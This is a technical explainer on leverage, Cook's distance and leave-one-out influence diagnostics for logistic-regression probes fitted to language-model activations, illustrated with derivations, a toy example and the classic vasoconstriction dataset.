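# Leverage and influence diagnostics for logistic-regression probes on model activations

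## What is a logistic probe, and what does it mean for one example to determine it?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network encodes some property of its input, such as whether a statement is true or an email is spam. A common choice is logistic regression, a linear model whose fitted weights form a vector in the same space as the activations. Researchers often treat this vector as the direction in which the network represents the property. They compare such directions with one another and add them to the activations to steer the network's behaviour. Leverage and influence diagnostics come from regression statistics and measure how much a fitted model depends on each of its examples. They are worth applying to probes because a handful of prompts, rather than the concept, might determine the direction.

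A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation $x$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. To get one vector for a whole prompt, the experimenter takes the activation at the last token or averages the activations across tokens. A probe dataset consists of $n$ such vectors, each with a label $y$ equal to 1 or 0.

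Probes are often fitted to long activation vectors with small datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,200 statements for most of its kinds of truth, with activations of 8,192 numbers from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 activations from prompts in which the system's and the user's instructions conflict. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted one probe for each of six moral categories, such as care and fairness, on 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) went down to between one and ten positive examples, with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

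Here, "training examples" means the labelled activations used to fit the probe, not the texts used to train the language model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which of a language model's fine-tuning examples raise its activation along a given probe direction.

### The probe as a weighted sum of its examples

A logistic probe turns an activation into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ a single number, the intercept. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize

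$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term is the ridge penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights and a smoother fit. The scikit-learn library uses $C = 1/\lambda$ instead, so the $C = 1$ in Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes means $\lambda = 1$. The probe direction is $w/\lVert w\rVert$, the weight vector scaled to length one.

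At the minimum the gradient is zero. The derivative of one example's loss with respect to its score $w\cdot x_i+b$ is $p_i - y_i$, and the chain rule multiplies this by $x_i$. Setting the whole gradient with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\lambda w - \sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_i = 0$, and therefore

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i .$$

So the probe is a sum of its training activations, each weighted by its residual $y_i - p_i$, the label minus the fitted probability. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved the same identity for the last layer of a deep network in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Their constant, $1/(2\lambda n)$, differs only because they average the loss and leave out the factor of one half in the penalty. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the identity to a general theorem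 about penalized linear models.

The identity requires a positive $\lambda$ and, as Yeh and colleagues stress, a solver that reaches the stationary point with high precision. Not every published probe meets these requirements. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, ran the Adam optimizer for 50 passes on the logistic loss and stated no penalty. The final weights from such a run depend on the starting weights and the step size as well as the data, so the identity does not describe them.

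If the intercept is not penalized, the loss's derivative with respect to it is $0$ at the optimum when $\sum_i (y_i-p_i)=0$, so the residuals of the positives and negatives have equal totals with opposite signs. Therefore $w$ points from the residual-weighted average of the negatives to that of the positives. A difference-of-means probe uses the plain averages instead. With a single positive example, that example's activation is the positive average, and it carries half of the total absolute weight in the sum for $w$.

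Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments with the fewest positives come close to that situation. They also reweighted the loss to balance the classes, so with five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted as much as 350 negatives. Their solver also penalizes the intercept, so the two classes' totals need not match exactly, but the few positives still supply all of the positive total. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over their five best kinds of probe. But these scores are also averaged over random draws of the data, so they don't show how closely the directions from different draws agree.

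### Why one example can matter

Each example contributes a term of length $|y_i-p_i|\,\lVert x_i\rVert/\lambda$, so an activation with a large norm can contribute a lot even when the probe fits it fairly well. The residual $y_i-p_i$ never exceeds one in size and is close to zero when the probe classifies the example correctly with confidence. A mislabeled example with an activation of ordinary norm can therefore outweigh many correctly labeled ones.

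To see the effect of isolation in the formula, suppose that $x_i$ has a part $v$ at right angles to every other training activation. No other term in the sum has a component along $v$, so the component of $w$ in that direction is $(y_i-p_i)\lVert v\rVert/\lambda$. Deleting the example removes that component. With 64 activations in 2,048 dimensions, every activation has such a part unless it is an exact linear combination of the others, but the size of that part varies. Leverage measures this kind of isolation as the share of the fit's curvature along an example's activation that the example itself supplies.

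Ranking the examples by the length of their terms does not identify which one determines the probe, as a small case shows. Suppose $u$ is a unit vector and there are a hundred activations: fifty at $+u$ with label 1, forty-nine at $-u$ with label 0, and one at $+u$ with label 0. We fit a probe without an intercept and with $\lambda = 0.01$. Every term points along $u$ or against it, so $w$ is a multiple of $u$, and solving the stationarity condition gives $w = 4.55\,u$.

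The odd example's term in the sum is about $-99\,u$, and the other ninety-nine terms add up to about $103.5\,u$. Refitting the probe without the odd example gives $7.22\,u$, not the $103.5\,u$ left by deleting its term from the sum. The other examples' residuals were that large only because the odd example offset their contribution to the weights. Without it, they shrink from about 0.0105 to 0.0007.

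### The leave-one-out refit

The ground truth is therefore a refit: remove example $i$, minimize the same objective on the remaining $n-1$ examples, and compare the new weight vector $w_{(-i)}$ with the old one. The difference is the deletion effect. Subtracting the identity for one fit from the identity for the other splits it into two parts,

$$w_{(-i)}-w=-\frac{1}{\lambda}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(p_j-p_j^{(-i)}\big)\,x_j ,$$

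where $p_j^{(-i)}$ is the fitted probability of example $j$ after the deletion. The first part is the lost term, and the second is the adjustment of everyone else. In the toy case the adjustment cancels most of the loss, and it does so for ordinary examples as well: with the odd one gone, each remaining activation supplies 0.073 of the probe's length, but deleting one of them shortens the probe by only 0.009.

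With a positive $\lambda$, the objective has exactly one minimum in $w$. Two converged fits can therefore differ only because of their data or settings, not a random seed, so refitting is a much cleaner standard for probes than for whole networks. Kowal and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as requiring too much computation to be practical even for small models, but for a linear probe on stored activations it is feasible, if tedious. The settings have to stay the same between fits. Averaging the loss, as Yeh and colleagues do, while keeping $\lambda$ fixed slightly weakens the penalty on the total loss with each deletion. Anyone who rescales the features before fitting also has to decide whether to recompute the scaling after a deletion.

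Other kinds of refit don't isolate the effect of a single example. Reblitz-Richardson rightly worried that a probe fitted to 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions may have solid accuracy but a noisy direction, and used a bootstrap to check. Each bootstrap draw takes 32 sentence pairs with replacement from the 32 available, which on average leaves out slightly more than a third of them, and the probe is then refitted. After 200 draws, the direction is called stable if its average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten logistic probes on separate sets of 500 examples from one dataset. They call the probes diverse because the cosines between their directions were low. These probes used the activations of an actual language model, and the low cosines hint that probe directions depend on the sample. They don't show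 that any one of the 500 examples matters much, because 500 small effects could produce the same disagreement as three large ones, and only deletions can distinguish these cases.

### What should count as a change

An example determines the probe if deleting it changes the result we care about, so the answer depends on which result we choose. We could, for example, look at the vector $w$, the angle between the old and new directions, the scores on held-out activations, or the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

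In the toy case, deleting one of the hundred examples lengthened $w$ by 59 percent but did not change its direction. The AUROC on any held-out data also stayed the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The probe did become more confident, with its probability for an activation at $+u$ rising from 0.990 to 0.999. Ranking examples by the change in $\lVert w\rVert$ would therefore put the odd one far ahead of the rest, even though deleting any one of the hundred has no effect on the direction.

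The angle has a weakness of its own. Add to $w$ a second vector of equal length, at right angles to it, along which the activations hardly vary. The direction turns by 45 degrees and the scores stay nearly the same, apart from a constant shift. This matters in practice because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions; Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their data below 100, out of 8,192. They therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

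$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_1}\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\, w_2}} .$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the weighted cosine between the two datasets' probes predicted the AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the same measure to compare five refits of a linear detector on features from an image model rather than a language model.

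Sometimes the measures agree. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares truth probes fitted before and after the language model was fine-tuned to play a persona. The weight vectors had a cosine of about 0.97 (an angle of about 14 degrees), and for the Darwin persona the two probes' scores on 14,400 statements still had a rank correlation of 0.99.

When a probe is used only as a detector, a change in its direction is harmless if the scores and AUROC stay the same. The direction itself matters when someone reads it as the network's representation of a concept or steers with it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of linear probe to the same conflicts. The best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, yet the average absolute cosines between the directions ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Adding the average of four logistic directions, one per conflict,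 to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system's instruction from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the classes raised it only to 0.156. A single logistic probe fitted to all four conflicts together pointed nearly the same way as the average but steered less well, which they attributed to the conflicts with the largest displacements dominating its weights. If a refitted direction will be used for steering, the safest test would be to steer with it.

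### Rebuilding a probe from ten activations

Leask and Al Moubayed found that they could rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten model activations while keeping the probe's performance on its task. The identity above instead sums over all $n$ training examples. Their result is not, at least by itself, evidence that ten examples determine a probe.

A sparse rebuild starts from a finished vector. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes a related method for decomposing activations. It picks the stored activation that best matches the target, subtracts the target's projection onto it, and repeats on the remainder. The procedure uses no labels and no refitting, and the stored activations need not come from a probe's training set. Its coefficients are chosen to reproduce the target, whereas those in the identity are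 residuals divided by $\lambda$.

The toy case shows that an activation can rebuild the probe even if its example did not determine the fit. Any one of the hundred activations, suitably scaled, rebuilds the probe exactly, but deleting an ordinary example changes almost nothing because its many duplicates remain. The one example whose deletion changes the length of $w$ by more than half has the same activation as fifty others, so no rebuild could single it out. A rebuild can also preserve task performance without preserving the probe's direction, since equally useful directions can lie far apart. A ten-activation rebuild does provide a compact description of the probe, which may be readable if the prompts behind the activations have something in common. Testing whether those prompts determined the fit requires refitting the probe without them.

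## How are leverage, Cook's distance and one-step deletion computed for a logistic probe?

Refitting a probe without each example in turn takes $n$ extra fits. For least squares, a formula gives every leave-one-out fit exactly from a single fit. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) extended this formula to logistic regression, where it is approximate. The formula uses only quantities that the fitting software has already computed.

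### Least squares

Stack the examples as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Least squares chooses the weights $w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the fitted values are

$$\hat y = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The matrix in front of $y$ is called the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into $\hat y$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of example $j$'s label in the fitted value of example $i$. The diagonal entry $h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage of example $i$, the amount its fitted value changes when its label increases by one.

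Ding (2024) proves in *Linear Model and Extensions* that leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages $k/n$ over the examples, where $k$ is the number of fitted coefficients. Ding also proves that if the model has an intercept, the leverage of example $i$ is $h_i = 1/n + D_i^2/(n-1)$, where $D_i$ is the Mahalanobis distance of $x_i$ from the mean, which is measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. So in least squares, leverage measures how far an example lies from the mean, regardless of its label.

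The exact leave-one-out formula, with $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$, is

$$w_{(-i)}-w=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The refitted model's error on the deleted example is therefore $e_i/(1-h_i)$, where $e_i$ is the original residual and $h_i$ is the leverage. At a leverage of 0.5, deleting the example doubles the error, so a small residual on a high-leverage example is weak evidence that the other examples support its label.

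### Pregibon's extension

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, and software usually fits it by iteration. In Newton's method each iteration is itself a least-squares problem in which example $i$ has the weight $s_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. This weight is the curvature of the example's loss with respect to its score. It peaks at 0.25, when the fitted probability is one half, and approaches zero as the probe becomes confident. With $S$ the diagonal matrix of these weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the objective) and the leverage are

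$$H=X^\top S X+\lambda I,\qquad h_i=s_i\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

Pregibon's diagnostics are for the maximum-likelihood fit, where $\lambda=0$. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalized version. To include an intercept, one appends a 1 to every activation and, if the intercept is unpenalized, sets its entry in $\lambda I$ to zero.

The leverage $h_i$ is the largest share of the total curvature that example $i$ contributes in any direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this share is largest along $v=H^{-1}x_i$. The total curvature in that direction is $v^\top Hv = x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, and example $i$ contributes $s_i(x_i^\top v)^2$ of it, so its share is $h_i$. When $\lambda$ is positive and applies to every coefficient, the penalty contributes some of the curvature in every direction, so $h_i$ stays below 1. The sum of the leverages, which is the effective degrees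 of freedom, is then less than the number of coefficients.

Leverage in a logistic probe depends on the labels as well as the activations, because $s_i$ depends on the fitted probability. Sources disagree about whether leverage still measures how much a label affects its own fitted value. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, say that $h_i$ equals $\partial p_i/\partial y_i$. Martín and Pardo (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Cook's distance in Logistic Regression Models*, deny this because the fitted probabilities are not the labels multiplied by the hat matrix. Differentiating the stationarity condition shows that a tiny change in $y_i$ changes $p_i$ by $h_i$ times as much, which supports Dorseuil and colleagues. But a real label can only switch between 0 and 1, and the derivative only approximates the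 effect of a change that large.

Many probes are fitted with class weights, like the one in which each of five positives counted as much as 350 negatives. The formulas in *Regression Diagnostics*, from the SAS statistics manual, account for these weights. If example $i$ has weight $c_i$ in the loss, $c_i$ multiplies both $s_i$ and the residual $y_i-p_i$. Leaving the weights out would make the rare class look far less influential than it is.

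### One Newton step

The one-step deletion estimate starts at the full fit $w$, removes example $i$ from the objective, and takes a single Newton step towards the new minimum. A Newton step subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient, so we need the gradient and Hessian of the objective without example $i$.

At $w$ the full gradient is zero. Taking out example $i$'s contribution, $(p_i-y_i)x_i$, therefore leaves a gradient of $(y_i-p_i)x_i$. The Hessian loses the example's curvature and becomes $H-s_ix_ix_i^\top$. The step is

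$$w_{(-i)}-w\approx (H-s_ix_ix_i^\top)^{-1}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Inverting a new matrix for every example would be slow. The Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of rank one, avoids this:

$$(H-s_ix_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_i=H^{-1}x_i+\frac{s_i\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}\,H^{-1}x_i=\frac{H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The last equality holds because the numerator of the fraction is $h_i$, and $1+h_i/(1-h_i)=1/(1-h_i)$. Hence

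$$w_{(-i)}-w\approx\frac{(p_i-y_i)\,H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The one-step deletion formula has the same form as the least-squares formula. *TRAK* (2023), a method for tracing the outputs of large networks to their training data, also uses a single Newton step for logistic regression.

In an unpenalized fit, an example can have a leverage of exactly 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. According to the R Project's manual page *Regression Diagnostics*, R returns no value in this case because dropping the example would normally drop a variable from the model too. A ridge penalty on every coefficient prevents the division by zero.

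The influence function comes from a slightly different question. Instead of deleting the example, reduce the weight of its loss from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ and ask how fast the minimum moves. The new minimum satisfies

$$\lambda w+\sum_j(p_j-y_j)x_j-\epsilon\,(p_i-y_i)x_i=0 .$$

Differentiating at $\epsilon=0$ gives $dw/d\epsilon=(p_i-y_i)H^{-1}x_i$. Extrapolating linearly to $\epsilon=1$, a full deletion, gives the influence-function estimate. It lacks the one-step estimate's factor of $1/(1-h_i)$ because the Hessian $H$ still includes example $i$. At a leverage of 0.01 the two estimates differ by one percent, and at 0.5 the influence-function estimate is half the one-step estimate.

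*Under the Influence* (2026) derives the influence function in the same way for general models. The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which is the case for a converged ridge-penalized probe.

### Cook's distance and DFBETA

The estimated change, call it $\Delta_i$, has as many entries as the probe has coefficients. Cook's distance reduces it to one number by measuring it in the metric of the fit's curvature:

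$$C_i=\Delta_i^\top H\Delta_i=\frac{(y_i-p_i)^2}{s_i}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

The first factor is the square of the Pearson residual, which is the ordinary residual divided by $\sqrt{s_i}$, the standard deviation of a label that equals 1 with probability $p_i$. An example has a large Cook's distance only if it has both a poor fit and some leverage. In the toy case, one of the fifty-one activations at $+u$ has the opposite label to the other fifty. All hundred activations have a leverage of 0.0099, but the one with the opposite label has a Cook's distance of 0.96, while each of the others has about 0.0001.

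Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, divides Cook's distance by the number of coefficients, which doesn't change the ranking. His formula has one fewer factor of $1-h_i$ outside the residual because he has already standardized the residual. SAS also reports a variant with $1-h_i$ in place of its square, $(y_i-p_i)^2h_i/\big(s_i(1-h_i)\big)$, which measures the same $\Delta_i$ using the curvature of the remaining data. Dorseuil and colleagues derive this expression as an estimate of how much the example's own loss rises when it is left out.

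In an unpenalized fit, $H^{-1}$ estimates the covariance of the coefficients, so Cook's distance compares the shift in the coefficients with their sampling uncertainty. That interpretation fails under a strong ridge penalty, but $C_i$ still measures the shift, weighted by the curvature of the objective.

DFBETA is the change in each coefficient, and DFBETAS is the same change divided by the coefficient's standard error. Both show which part of the model an example affects. SAS subtracts the new coefficients from the old, so its signs are the reverse of those of $\Delta_i$. In ordinary regression each coefficient belongs to a named predictor, whereas a single one of a probe's 8,192 coordinates usually means little by itself. For a probe it is more useful to keep the whole vector, leave out the intercept, and split the rest into a part $a$ along the probe direction and a part $\Delta_\perp$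 at right angles to it. The first changes the length of the probe. The direction turns by

$$\arctan\frac{\lVert\Delta_\perp\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert+a}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The same vector also gives the estimated change in the score of any activation $z$, which is $z^\top\Delta_i$ plus the change in the intercept.

### The vasoconstriction data

Pregibon illustrated his diagnostics on data that Finney published in 1947. In each of 39 tests, a subject took one deep breath and the experimenter recorded whether the blood vessels in the skin of the fingers constricted. The tests come from three subjects, who contributed 9, 8 and 22, according to the *vaso* help page in the R package robustbase. Following Pregibon, analysts usually treat the tests as independent.

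The two predictors are the logarithms of the volume of air the subject inhaled and the rate of inhalation. *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, in the documentation for the Python library statsmodels, gives an intercept of $-2.88$ and coefficients of 4.56 for log rate and 5.18 for log volume. With three coefficients, including the intercept, and 39 observations, the average leverage is 0.077.

The first columns below come from SAS's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, with the fitted probabilities calculated from its Pearson residuals. The last two columns are one-step estimates for the two-number weight vector, calculated from SAS's DFBETAS and statsmodels' standard errors.

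| Observation | Constricted? | Fitted probability | Pearson residual | Leverage | Cook's distance | Change in length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0.07 | 3.52 | 0.087 | 1.29 | +37% | 0.2° |
| 18 | yes | 0.11 | 2.91 | 0.095 | 0.98 | +32% | 0.6° |
| 31 | yes | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.246 | 0.17 | −1% | 2.5° |
| 32 | no | 0.0000005 | −0.0007 | 0.00002 | 0.00000000001 | 0% | 0.0° |

Observations 4 and 18 are breaths of modest volume and rate after which the vessels constricted, although the predicted probability of constriction was about one in ten or less. Their leverage is close to average, so a search by leverage would miss them, but their Cook's distances are roughly five or more times as large as any other observation's. Deleting observation 4 would move each coefficient by about one standard error.

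Observation 31 combines a large volume with a low rate and has the largest leverage, three times the average. The model fits it reasonably well, and its Cook's distance is only 0.17. (The commentary by statsmodels names observation 13 as the one with the largest leverage, but its own output has 0.163 for observation 13 and 0.246 for observation 31.)

The ranking changes if observations are ranked by their effect on the probe's direction. Observation 4 has the largest Cook's distance, but deleting it hardly turns the weight vector because both coefficients grow in nearly the same proportion. Deleting observation 31 turns the vector about fifteen times as far and leaves its length almost the same. Deleting observation 19 or 29, whose Cook's distances are about 0.2, also turns it by roughly 2.5 degrees. A probe audit that ranked examples only by Cook's distance could therefore use its refits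 on examples that affect the probe's confidence and miss those that affect its direction.

In logistic regression, an observation far from the rest can have low leverage. Observation 32 has a rate of 0.03, by far the lowest in the data, and a least-squares fit on the same predictors would give it a leverage of 0.59. The logistic fit gives it the smallest leverage of all, because its fitted probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the weight $s_i$ is nearly zero. SAS warns that when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, leverage may be greatly reduced and is no longer a good indicator of how far out an observation lies.

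The rate in the table is also probably a misprint. According to the R help page *vasoconstriction*, Finney's plots show it as 0.30. None of these diagnostics would have caught the error. They are meant to find observations that affect the fit, and deleting this one has practically no effect, so they are not a general check on data quality.

### Why one step tends to fall short

A Newton step uses the curvature at the old fit and treats it as constant. In least squares the curvature is constant, so one step reaches the new minimum, but in logistic regression the curvature changes with the fitted probabilities.

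In the toy case, the probe has length 4.55 and the curvature along it is 1.045 before the odd example is deleted. The influence function predicts that deletion will increase the length by 0.947 and the one-step estimate predicts 0.957, but refitting increases it by 2.67. The leverage correction hardly helps because the leverage is only 0.0099. As the other examples' residuals shrink, their weights $s_j$ also shrink, which flattens the objective and reduces the curvature to 0.082 at the new minimum. Repeated Newton steps take the length to 5.51, 6.35, 6.95, 7.19 and finally 7.22, so the first step covers a little over a third of the distance.

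The one-step estimate can also overstate the change. Deleting an example that supports the probe shortens the probe, which moves the remaining probabilities towards one half and raises the curvature. In the toy case, deleting an ordinary example shortens the probe by 0.01006, and the one-step estimate is 0.01011. Large changes tend to come from deleting badly fitted examples that keep the weights small, so the typical error is an understatement. According to the statsmodels documentation, one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes and too small for large ones, but they still identify the influential observations.

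In the vasoconstriction data, observations 4 and 18 together keep the coefficients small. One Newton step that deletes both at once, calculated from the published diagnostics, gives coefficients of about 8.2 for log rate and 9.0 for log volume. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) reports 31.4 and 38.9 without the two observations, with standard errors of 19 and 25. These estimates come from a robust method with its tuning parameter at 0.1, where 0 would be maximum likelihood, so they are not quite the refit that the step approximates, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap. Without the two observations, the model separates the outcomes almost perfectly, so little stops the weights of an unpenalized fit from growing. The weight vector's direction changes by only about 2.5 degrees, while its length grows from 6.9 to 50.

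A ridge penalty limits this kind of error because it keeps the curvature from falling below $\lambda$. In the toy case, $\lambda$ was 0.01, which was too low to help much.

Estimating the change in loss linearly from the change in weights can understate it further. Dorseuil and colleagues show this for least squares, where the one-step change in the weights is exact. At a leverage of 0.5, the linear estimate of the increase in the deleted example's loss is two thirds of the true increase if it uses the one-step change, and one third if it uses the influence function. This error is easy to avoid by computing the loss at the estimated new weights, as Zou and colleagues do. The error from the changing curvature remains, and measuring its size with thousands of dimensions requires comparison with refits.

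### Why the packages give no general cutoff

SAS gives no cutoff for a large Cook's distance because the distributions of these diagnostic statistics are not known in general. It recommends plotting the values and looking for ones that stand out. R does flag observations with an asterisk, but R Project's *Regression Deletion Diagnostics* warns that outside ordinary linear models the values are approximations that can be poor when some cases have large influence.

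Martín and Pardo derived a large-sample distribution for Cook's distance. If the model is correct, the Cook's distance of observation $i$ is distributed approximately as $h_i/(1-h_i)$ times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The multiplier depends on the observation's own leverage, so a value that is unremarkable for one observation may be extreme for another. As a compromise, they set a single cutoff by averaging $h_i/(1-h_i)$ over all observations and multiplying by a chi-square quantile. For the vasoconstriction data, the cutoff at the 5 percent level is about 0.33, which only observations 4 and 18 exceed. The statsmodels example instead uses a cutoff of twice the mean Cook's distance, which observation 19 barely exceeds.

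Neither cutoff transfers easily to a probe. Martín and Pardo's result assumes many repeated trials at each setting of the predictors, so that residuals become approximately normal. A probe dataset usually has one label per activation. For a given activation and fitted probability, the squared Pearson residual can then take only two values, $(1-p_i)/p_i$ if the label is 1 and $p_i/(1-p_i)$ if it is 0, so it does not follow a chi-square distribution. If a probe is confident about an example whose label is wrong, the squared residual will be enormous whether or not the probe's direction depends on that example. The defensible use of these numbers is to rank the examples, by estimated turn as well as by Cook's distance, and then refit without those at the top.

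## What happens to leverage when activations have more dimensions than there are examples?

Unlike the vasoconstriction data, probe datasets often have fewer examples than the probe has coefficients. Ying and colleagues, for example, have 8,192 coefficients for about 1,200 statements. Without a penalty, every leverage then equals 1, and logistic regression has no finite solution to diagnose. A ridge penalty fixes both problems, but leverage then depends on the penalty as well as the data.

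### Every least-squares leverage becomes 1

When $d>n$, the matrix $X^\top X$ has $d$ rows but a rank of at most $n$. It has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels equally well. The usual choice is the shortest of them, $w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, which exists if no activation is a linear combination of the others. Its fitted values are

$$\hat y=XX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y=y ,$$

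so the hat matrix is the identity. Each example's fitted value is simply its own label, every leverage is 1 and every residual is 0. The leave-one-out error $e_i/(1-h_i)$ becomes $0/0$.

Soale and Lukman (2025), in *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression*, say that the classical Cook's distance does not apply directly when there are more dimensions than examples. Their replacement fits a linear model around each observation, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. This sparsity makes sense when each predictor is a named gene and most genes are irrelevant, but it is less natural for the coordinates of a probe.

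The $0/0$ does not mean that deletions have no effect. Write $a=(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ for the coefficients of the activations in $w$, and $v_i$ for the part of $x_i$ at right angles to all the other activations. Solving the shortest-fit problem again without example $i$ gives

$$\lVert w_{(-i)}-w\rVert=|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert .$$

The examples can still differ a lot in this quantity. Leverage no longer registers the difference.

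### Separable classes have no finite logistic fit

Data are separable if some hyperplane puts all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. If weights $w$ and intercept $b$ separate the data correctly, doubling both moves every score further in the correct direction and lowers every example's loss. Repeated doubling brings the total loss toward zero, but no finite weights reach zero.

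Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, credit Albert and Anderson (1984) with showing that a finite fit exists exactly when the classes overlap. The classes overlap when every hyperplane has at least one example strictly on the wrong side. A hyperplane that makes no errors therefore rules out a finite fit, even if it passes through some examples.

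When $d\ge n$ and the activations are linearly independent, a linear probe can separate the training examples under any labelling, even a random one, because some $w$ satisfies $w\cdot x_i=1$ for every positive and $w\cdot x_i=-1$ for every negative. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the concept.

Classes become linearly separable well before $d$ reaches $n$. Cover showed that large datasets with coin-flip labels become separable once $d/n$ exceeds one half. Candès and Sur extended this result to Gaussian features and labels that depend on them through a logistic model. The threshold falls as this dependence strengthens, approaching zero in the limit. Class imbalance also lowers it. If 90 percent of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no signal, the predicted threshold is 0.255. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite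 fit existed in every run below $d/n = 0.24$ and in none above 0.28.

The threshold does not depend on the features' covariance, provided it is non-singular, because an invertible change of coordinates turns one separating hyperplane into another. Separation is therefore just as likely when activations vary mostly along a few directions, since a direction with hardly any variance contributes as much to it as the direction with the most. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar threshold for elliptical features, whose norms can vary more than those of Gaussian features.

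An unpenalized fit can be poor even when it exists. *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features. The fit was finite, but its coefficients were systematically too large and its predictions were overconfident. Its test accuracy was 0.70, when the best possible was 0.77. The average leverage in such a fit is already $800/4{,}000=0.2$.

On separable data without a penalty, the weights a solver returns depend on when it stops. If $d\ge n$, the logistic leverages are also all 1 no matter when it stops, because multiplying each activation by $\sqrt{s_i}$ leaves the activations linearly independent.

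### The penalized hat matrix

A positive $\lambda$ makes the Hessian $H=X^\top SX+\lambda I$ invertible and gives the logistic loss a finite minimum. The leverages are the diagonal entries of $S^{1/2}XH^{-1}X^\top S^{1/2}$. This expression involves a $d\times d$ inverse, but an equivalent one needs only an $n\times n$ inverse. Let

$$M=S^{1/2}XX^\top S^{1/2},\qquad M_{ij}=\sqrt{s_is_j}\;x_i\cdot x_j .$$

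Write $A=S^{1/2}X$, so that $M=AA^\top$. Multiplying out shows that $(A^\top A+\lambda I)A^\top=A^\top(AA^\top+\lambda I)$. Moving the inverses across gives

$$A(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top=M(M+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the hat matrix of the penalized probe. For 1,200 examples in 8,192 dimensions, $M$ has 1.44 million entries and the Hessian has 67 million. Since $M(M+\lambda I)^{-1}=I-\lambda(M+\lambda I)^{-1}$, each leverage satisfies $1-h_i=\lambda\big[(M+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ii}>0$, so it is below 1.

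If the intercept is unpenalized, we subtract the mean activation, weighted by $s_i$, from every activation before forming $M$, then add $s_i/\sum_j s_j$ to each resulting leverage.

Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ be the eigenvalues of $M$, which measure the curvature that the data supply in $n$ perpendicular directions. The effective degrees of freedom are then

$$\mathrm{df}=\sum_i h_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda}.$$

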